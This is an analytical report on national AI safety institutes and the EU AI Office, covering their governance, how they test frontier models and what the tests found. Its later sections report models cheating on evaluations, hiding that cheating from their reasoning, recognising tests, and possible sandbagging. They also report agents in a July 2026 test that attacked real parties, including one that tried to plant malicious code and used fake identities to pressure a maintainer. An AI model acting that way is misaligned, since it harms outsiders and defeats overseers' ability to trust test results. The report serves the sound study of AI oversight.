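Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and immediately abolished DSIT. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The same department will therefore encourage officials to use AI and oversee the institute that looks for its risks.

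People in the industry disliked the upheaval. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Such departures matter more to a body that competes with AI companies for staff than to an ordinary government office. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimates that creating a new department initially costs £15 million or more, not counting lost productivity.

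It is unclear how far the transfer has gone. The web page for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 30 November, still described the institute as part of DSIT, though the website may just have been out of date.

The letter is better evidence of how the institute works with Downing Street. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter said that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. It also expressed a belief, qualified as "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted it to a parliamentary committee the same day.

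In 2026, both governments brought their testers closer to the head of government. Britain announced its change in a public fact sheet, whereas the American move became known through unnamed officials. The British change led, at least on this occasion, to the publication of an alarming assessment. But one letter is limited evidence. The institute published it because Burnham asked, and it helped his campaign for an international agreement on AI, but future prime ministers are not obliged to make such requests.

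### Promises of a law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said he would put the companies' voluntary commitments into law and make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. Neither had happened by the end of November 2026. A submission to a parliamentary inquiry noted that the consultation on the bill had been delayed and that the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". It predicted a law so narrow that it would do little about systems already in use.

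The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament and from several parties, conducted the inquiry. On 14 September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). It found that existing British law applies to AI mainly when someone uses it, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block the release. The committee pointed out that the institute does test models before release, but only with the developers' consent.

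The committee wanted heavier duties for riskier systems and outright bans on some practices, such as subliminal techniques. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* also lists developing artificial general intelligence and superintelligence among the possible bans, with the details to follow a public consultation. Discrimination was one of the committee's three main concerns, but the institute dropped the subject in 2025, so even a much stronger institute would leave much of the committee's complaint unanswered.

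There are respectable arguments against a single regulator. At least 13 British regulators already have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and witnesses warned a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that new powers would not be enough without money and closer cooperation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said it did not think the privacy problems "insurmountable under the current legislation". Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, argued in a June debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026) that existing regulators should apply a shared set of principles. These arguments are strongest where AI is one tool among others, as in a bank or a hospital, whose regulator knows the business. They are weaker for an unreleased frontier model, because it does not yet belong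 to any sector and none of the 13 regulators can examine it.

A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on that gap in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The MPs praised the institute but said that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. They listed ten gaps in British safeguards, with the lack of statutory powers of access second.

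The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training, delay or block a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

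Keeping the institute separate from the regulator seems sensible. A company that shows the institute an unfinished model gets useful findings and risks little. If the same testers could fine the company, its lawyers would want to vet every conversation. But a separate regulator would need its own experts, who are scarce, or would have to rely on the institute's. Relying on the institute's experts might make companies cautious with both bodies.

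The government has not accepted either committee's plan. The day after the human rights committee reported, Stan (2026) wrote that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by Alex Sobel, the committee's chair (*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The only bill in that announcement deals with cybersecurity.

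### Eight other national bodies

Other countries have copied the idea of the British institute more than its design. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to promote the "safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI", but *The AI Safety Institute Network*, by the Centre for Future Generations, found that each could decide what this meant and how its institute should work. The following table gives each body's host and tasks as its government described them when setting it up or announcing it. "Unconfirmed" marks figures that lack a reliable official source.

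| Body | Host | Legal basis | Money and staff | Main work | Power to demand a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AI Safety Institute (2024) | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | No statute of its own | Unconfirmed | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming | None |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute (2024) | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Unconfirmed | Research on testing, joint tests | None known |
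| South Korea: AI Safety Institute (2024) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, which the state funds | Government decision at first; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute | Unconfirmed | Evaluation and safety research | None known for the institute |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | No statute of its own | CA$50 million over five years; staff unconfirmed | Research, partly through the research organisation CIFAR | None known |
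| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute (announced 2025) | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, with a group of research institutions | Government programme | Unconfirmed | Research suited to Indian languages and conditions | None known |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute (announced 2025) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | Unconfirmed | Testing, advice to regulators | None known |
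| France: INESIA (2025) | No separate organisation; existing state bodies share the work | Government decision | Unconfirmed | Evaluation research, recurring test campaigns | None known |
| China: China AI Safety and Development Association (2025) | A group of universities, laboratories and think tanks | Unclear | Unconfirmed | Research exchange, representing China abroad | None known for the association |

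The Canadian institute's budget, as given in Wikipedia's article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, works out to CA$10 million a year, less than the US institute's modest US$10 million. An institute of that size can do research and take part in joint tests, but it could hardly examine every frontier model before release, even if developers offered them.

An institute's host probably affects its work more than its name does. Singapore put its institute in a university and has concentrated on testing methods. France divided the work among existing bodies, including Inria, a computer science research institute, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. This saves the cost of a new agency and uses professional testers, but makes it less clear who is responsible for a missed danger.

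South Korea has gone furthest towards a legal basis. Its AI Basic Act provides for a safety institute, so a future minister would have to go through parliament to remove that provision. However, the Act gives the power to investigate companies to the ministry, while the institute does research.

China's association has no known power over any company and exists largely to meet foreign counterparts. But since 2023 the country's internet regulator has required companies to complete security assessments for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Comparing only the institutes therefore understates China's oversight of AI models. Chinese law requires no less checking than British law does, though the regulator pays close attention to political content.

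### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 as part of its own administration. The Commission's powers under the AI Act over the providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. ("Provider" is the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market, and for a frontier model that is usually the developer.)

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if there is reason to suspect an EU-wide risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model. The Office can demand access through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, including the source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

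Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses access for an evaluation, whereas a developer that refuses the British institute access risks only harm to its reputation.

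These powers have limits. The Act does not require providers to get the Office's approval before releasing a model. It mainly governs models on the European market, so a company could keep a disputed model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere. The Office must also tie its investigations to the Act's duties and risks, whereas the British institute can study whatever worries its scientists.

It is too early to say whether Britain's voluntary system or the EU's legal one finds more problems. A developer may show an unreleased model with its safeguards off to a tester it works with voluntarily, but show a regulator only what the law requires. Britain has probably learned more than the EU so far from cooperative companies. But a developer can end voluntary access whenever it wants, so the EU is better prepared for a company with something to hide.

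### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are the institutes and similar offices of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. Its mission statement describes them as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, help governments and the public understand the risks, and suggest ways to reduce them (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Australia joined a year before it announced its own institute. India and China are not members.

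The United States was the network's first chair. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and removing it from the network's name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in. The United States was still listed as a member in 2026, although the US institute's tasks no longer included cooperation with foreign counterparts.

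The new name also describes a more modest aim. A regulator in Brussels and an American agency ordered to resist foreign regulation can agree on how to count the tasks a model completes, even though they are unlikely to agree on which models are safe enough.

Even joint testing has turned out to be hard. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tried it on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, for the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Singapore later led the most instructive exercise for comparisons between countries. Participants from nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Japanese, French, Kiswahili and Telugu, to find out whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts.

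The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the grading both varied with the language and the type of harm. The teams had a second AI model and human reviewers grade the answers, and the two sets of grades did not always match. The participants concluded that translations must fit the local culture, that testers need to check the instructions they give an AI judge, and that human graders need clearer guidelines.

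This is a serious difficulty for anyone comparing national results. Suppose testers in Nairobi and Tokyo report different refusal rates for the same model. The model may behave worse in one language, or one team may have translated the prompts more bluntly or graded more strictly. Nobody can tell which explanation is correct without the prompts, the settings and the grading rules. In another exercise, on AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision), the members focused more on problems of method than on the scores, which seems the right priority.

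At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network presented its first guidance on good practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators as well as governments. It advises them to first define what a test is for and choose tasks to match. To make results comparable, they should pay attention to the settings under which the model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. The guidance also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a test that doesn't do this thoroughly can make a dangerous model look harmless. It also covers keeping logs and finding faults in the test itself.

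Three members of the network published papers on questions it had left open. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about a test, except for details that would help people build a weapon or break a safeguard, or that might leak into the training data of later models. The French body considered how to test with too little time, computing power and access. It advised testers to ask first what decision their result could change, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The French paper may be the most useful of the three for a body with a small budget.

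The network cannot make binding rules, and there is no evidence yet that its guidance makes national results agree. Burnham wants to go further through the G20, a group of large economies that includes India and China and that Britain will chair in 2027. Burnham has asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards, though it is unclear whether the effort will succeed.

### What helps an institute survive a change of government?

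Only three of these national bodies have been through a transfer of power between rival parties: the British in July 2024, the American in January 2025 and the South Korean in June 2025. All three survived. Three cases are too few to prove much, but they show that a change of governing party does not always end such a body.

The British and American institutes survived changes of government without a statute. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act before the presidency changed hands, but the Act came into force only afterwards, so at most its passage showed that the institute had support beyond one party. A law may matter more for what an institute can do than for whether it exists. The EU's law is the clearest example, since repealing the AI Office's powers would require the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

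The institutes did not need a lot of money to operate. The American one ran on $10 million a year. But better-funded institutes do seem to have more influence, because money pays for the staff and computing that make an institute worth consulting. A budget that runs for several years also helps. DSIT's plan for the institute appears to have continued after DSIT ended, since the Treasury described the £120 million as additional.

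The effect of the host agency is less clear. The US institute belongs to NIST, which is more than a century old, and the Korean one also has a long-established host. That may have protected them, since an incoming government rarely thinks of closing a national laboratory. But the British institute survived the abolition of its three-year-old ministry, and NIST's age did not stop the White House from interfering with what the US institute published.

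Staff seem to matter most for the continuity of the work itself. The British institute kept its chair and built up a large technical team through two changes of prime minister, while the American one had three leaders in a few months of 2026. But it is hard to say whether good people make an institute valuable to politicians or stay because politicians already value it.

Britain's institute has not yet faced the harder test of a prime minister who finds its warnings inconvenient. Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham all wanted the institute to exist, and Burnham wanted its warnings heard. No law would prevent a less supportive prime minister from telling the institute to keep its warnings to itself.

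## How does an institute test a model, and what have the tests found?

Neither the British nor the American institute can require a developer to provide a model, so a test begins with an agreement. The developer gives the institute a version of its model. The institute's staff choose tasks, run them, compare the results with those of human experts, and report privately to the developer. They may also publish some of their findings.

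### The agreement

In April 2024, the US and UK institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. That August, the US institute signed its first agreements with AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major new models before and after their release. The UK institute (AISI) published the first joint tests in November and December, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

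In May 2026 the US institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its previously announced partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. The new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, and allow testing in classified environments. The White House reportedly made the institute take this announcement down, and Cybersecurity Dive had to change its link when the press release disappeared.

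According to the same announcement, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not define an evaluation, and its wording seems to include tests after release, so the number of models may be well below 40. The UK institute's figure is easier to interpret because it counts systems. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

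The people in government who know most about weapons work outside the US institute, which reaches them through the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), set up by the institute in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's members include its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024). Ten national laboratories also joined, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). MeriTalk reported that the taskforce covers subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

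Members of TRAINS can take part in an evaluation and comment on the results. This probably compensates for the institute's mandate to lead only unclassified evaluations. A chemist with a security clearance can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, and doesn't have to tell the developer or even the institute exactly why. The June 2026 order later gave classified cyber testing to other agencies.

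Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, said the institute would have to define and publish what it was testing for, as well as whom it was testing with. He has a point, because although the institute has published its benchmarks for Chinese models in some detail, developers can't tell from them which results would alarm the government.

The institute's March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) is meant to help federal buyers find out whether AI products work, which has little to do with whether an unreleased model could help an attacker. The GSA runs a platform called USAi, where federal agencies can try out and compare generative AI tools. As Smith reported in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (2026), the institute will help write guidelines for checks before deployment and build tools for measuring performance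 afterwards, with attention to security, reliability and each agency's tasks.

### What the developer hands over

The public version of a model will often refuse to help with a weapon, so testing that version does not show whether the model could help. Developers therefore frequently give testers versions with reduced safeguards. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and using classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse.

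OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this access in unusual detail. For tests of its protections against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the UK institute:

- versions of its models with certain guardrails removed
- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor users
- the option of switching off particular protections during a test

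It also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. Anthropic let both institutes test its systems at various stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK institute called such access necessary for the work.

Ordinary criminals don't have these advantages, and OpenAI pointed out that the access helped testers find failures that malicious users would have struggled to discover. A long list of flaws may therefore reflect generous access more than a dangerous product, and a developer that shares little could get a short list that makes its model look safer than it is.

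The right configuration depends on what the testers want to know. In July 2026 the US institute compared GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai, with American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that staff switched off the safeguards surrounding the American models to measure capability, and switched them on to measure how well the public versions resist misuse. The refusals that developers had trained into the models stayed active throughout, so even the capability scores may be a little low. The institute needed nobody's permission to test GLM-5.2, because anyone can download its weights.

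### Choosing the tasks and running them

The simplest test is a set of questions. AISI first gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. By the end of 2025 the best models were far ahead of the experts in biology and catching up with them in chemistry. Laboratory work involves more than answering questions, so the institute also tests whether models can write a protocol or work out why an experiment failed.

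To test hacking skills, both institutes use "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. A cyber range is harder because the model must get through a simulated network of many machines. In these tests the model runs as an agent, with software that lets it issue commands, read the output and try again.

Staff must also decide how long the agent may keep trying. They usually set the limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models get 2.5 million tokens in the UK institute's shorter cyber tasks and up to 100 million on its ranges, where the best models are still improving when they reach the limit. Any score therefore depends on the token limit, and a patient attacker with more money might do better.

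Small choices in the set-up also affect scores. When the US institute tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai had written to specify the format of the answers. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. A tester who left it out could easily have reported the lower scores as the model's level, even though the format of an answer isn't part of mathematical ability.

The UK institute also tracks progress by comparing models with experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes the method. Staff assign each short cyber task the time an expert would need, then estimate the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes of expert time. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 it had cut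 the estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded the faster trend.

The minutes are less precise than they look because the institute timed real experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. The trend seems more reliable than the individual values, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

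### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK institute's best-known result comes from a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

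Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is twice as good as the earlier one. Suppose a model has a fixed chance of finishing the range and each attempt is independent. If that chance were below about 7%, three or more successes in ten attempts would occur less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above about 65%, three or fewer successes would be just as rare. The 95% interval for 3 of 10 therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. The same calculation for 6 of 10 gives about 26% to 88%.

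| Model | Finished | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 30% | about 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 60% | about 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 30% | about 7% to 65% |

The intervals overlap a great deal. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version is probably better, but the stronger evidence is that it also finished the institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

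Three successes are enough to show that a model can carry out the attack, which is mainly what a government wants to know about a dangerous capability. A developer would need far more runs to support a claim that its model almost never does something.

It is unclear how far the result applies to real companies. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. The UK institute reasonably concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

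### Two Chinese models

The US institute's most detailed public results are about Chinese models. Its mandate gives it a motive to find fault with them, so its methods need close scrutiny.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the scores, it borrowed a method from the analysis of school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* gets a capability θᵢ, and each task *j* gets a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is

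pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and the institute then rescales them so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

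The institute concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own benchmarks had suggested about two months. Some of the difference comes from tests that DeepSeek left out of its report, including PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

In July the institute published scores for GLM-5.2 alongside those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models. The table below shows some of them, in percent.

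| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on known software flaws) | not tested | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (capture the flag) | 32 (partly estimated) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs; private) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
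| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The five models score nearly the same on science and mathematics, partly because the questions have become too easy to separate them. They differ more on the longer tasks. A model may have been trained on public questions and their answers, which would inflate its score, and this is a good reason to keep some tests private. But the Chinese models also trail on the two hacking benchmarks, which are public, so inflated scores can't fully explain the gaps.

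Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the US institute found it clearly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The institute rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and with Opus 4.6 in hacking, which was four months older. AISI used its own tests and also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but only with the older Opus 4.5 on its ranges, a lag of four to seven months. Because the two institutes used different tests, their agreement is better evidence than a more precise result from either one.

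The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building an attack. It answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it while it was working as an agent. The institute added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards.

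On the whole, the work looks fair. The institute chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, used the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced some of their published scores to check for mistakes. It also reported findings in DeepSeek's favor. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The main weakness is PortBench, a private test that outsiders cannot rerun.

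NIST may also spread the use of private tests. In July 2026 it unveiled a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas with exclusive data, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). If NIST withholds the data from developers, they will find it harder to train for the test, but everyone would then have to trust NIST's questions and grading.

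### The private report and what developers did with it

The testers tell the developer what they found before publishing anything. OpenAI's 2025 account contains the clearest cases of a product changing as a result.

The US institute examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. The staff at first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but then combined them with a way of misleading the AI model and got past the protections about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

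The UK institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards for longer, from May to August 2025. Its staff attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the staff attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The staff submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. According to OpenAI, the UK institute considered the safeguards much stronger by the end.

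For Anthropic, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* also reports that the institutes' findings informed changes to the company's defences.

These cases are persuasive evidence that the tests resulted in repairs, but they rely mostly on accounts from companies that have an interest in appearing cooperative. CAISI (2025) confirmed that its tests had led to "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. CyberScoop also relied on OpenAI for its description of the flaws. Still, OpenAI would have taken a foolish risk by inventing a dozen reports from a government body that could contradict it.

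There is much less evidence that testing has delayed a release. Neither OpenAI nor the institutes mentioned a delay in their accounts of this work. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article about GLM-5.2, the US government decided in June 2026 that only citizens could use two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company suspended Fable 5. But the article does not connect either decision with a government test. So far, the documented effect of testing is that developers fix particular flaws, often quickly, and release the product.

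### Too little time, and tasks that are too easy

Testing may take longer than a developer in a hurry will allow. The US institute had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and a set of benchmarks ready to use, and it completed its assessment 22 days after the model's release. Looking for unknown flaws can take months. The institutes have tried to avoid rushed testing before a launch by working with developers continuously, and OpenAI agrees that this yields more than a single test before release. AISI has also published a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, which leaves more computing power for results that are still uncertain.

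Continuous access also helps when a model changes after the test. The improvement in Mythos Preview between April and May came from a newer version with the same name, so no one could tell from the name that the earlier result was out of date.

The tasks become too easy as models improve. In the UK institute's set of short cyber tasks, the longest takes an expert 12 hours. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate the longest task they can handle. It keeps the limit so that it can compare models over the years, and admits that this understates what they can do.

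The institute is responding by building harder ranges with active defenders, which will also make the tests more realistic. This work will have to continue, because a test that took months to build may be useful for only a few generations of models.

### Models that cheat

A high score doesn't show a model's ability if the model got it by looking up the answer. The UK institute, AISI, defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task, or going beyond its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reported that every model the institute had checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

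The US institute had looked for successful cheating in its old records. Hamin and Edelman found in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) that at least 0.3% of results on one hacking benchmark came from models finding answers on the internet. On another, at least 4.8% came from models crashing a server instead of using the intended weakness. These percentages are much lower than the British ones because the US institute counted successful cheats, whereas the UK institute counted attempts.

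Testers can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. In the British tests, models described their cheating as wrong in less than half of cases, and often left no trace of it in their written reasoning. The UK institute says that its staff read the records of every evaluation it publishes and that, to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating affected the results. Hamin and Edelman recommend the same kind of review, along with clearer rules and fewer loopholes. Such review is sensible but slow, and the UK institute concedes that its methods may work less well as models improve.

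A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In April 2026 the UK institute reported an experiment with an agent confined to an isolated computer. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. That information would be enough for a model to act harmless during a test, although the experiment does not show that this agent changed its behaviour. The institute is studying ways to detect deliberate underperformance and has published a comparison of ten of them, but it has not claimed to have solved the problem.

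### When the test itself causes trouble

The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AISI describes a July 2026 test in which staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. They had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents unexpectedly took actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

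In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute has found no evidence of real harm. It stopped the runs within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

The set-up was partly to blame. In several runs, staff had misconfigured the instructions so that the task seemed impossible within its rules, and they had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute said it could not yet tell when an agent had understood that its actions were real.

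It has since tightened internet access, begun to introduce monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and added checks that each task is solvable. It also began to research such accidents, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of unauthorised attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. To find out what a model can do, testers still need a realistic setting and a model with its safeguards off, but the model can also do the most damage under those conditions.

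### What the institutes never see, and what the public never sees

Developers can decline testing. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before the model's release, although the company had been one of the institute's closest partners. Only selected American organisations could use the model. eWeek noted that a later test might still find problems, but that the institute had lost the chance to influence the safeguards before launch.

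The institutes have responded mainly by signing more agreements and making cooperation useful to the companies, though this would do little if a company decided to refuse. The UK institute expanded its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The US agreements also provide for assessments after release.

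Outsiders also see only what the institutes choose to publish. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST's news list showed only a handful of reports on particular models. There are decent reasons to keep some results private, since a report could teach criminals how to get past a safeguard or reveal a company's secrets. But the public can't tell whether a result was withheld for those reasons or because publishing it would be embarrassing or politically inconvenient.

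Both institutes have been fairly open about their methods, and other testers can learn a lot from what they publish. The US institute publishes its formula and much of its set-up, and has promised a fuller description of PortBench. The UK institute gives away the software it uses to run tests and read the records, and it voluntarily published a detailed account of the July incident.

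## What does the US voluntary testing framework of 2026 ask of developers?

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked developers to let the government examine certain frontier models before other outsiders can use them. Officials finished a framework for this in August but kept it private. On 29 September, six companies signed a separate one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to monitor their own models and bring in outside auditors. Both arrangements are voluntary and set no penalty for companies that stay out.

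### Why the administration turned to testing

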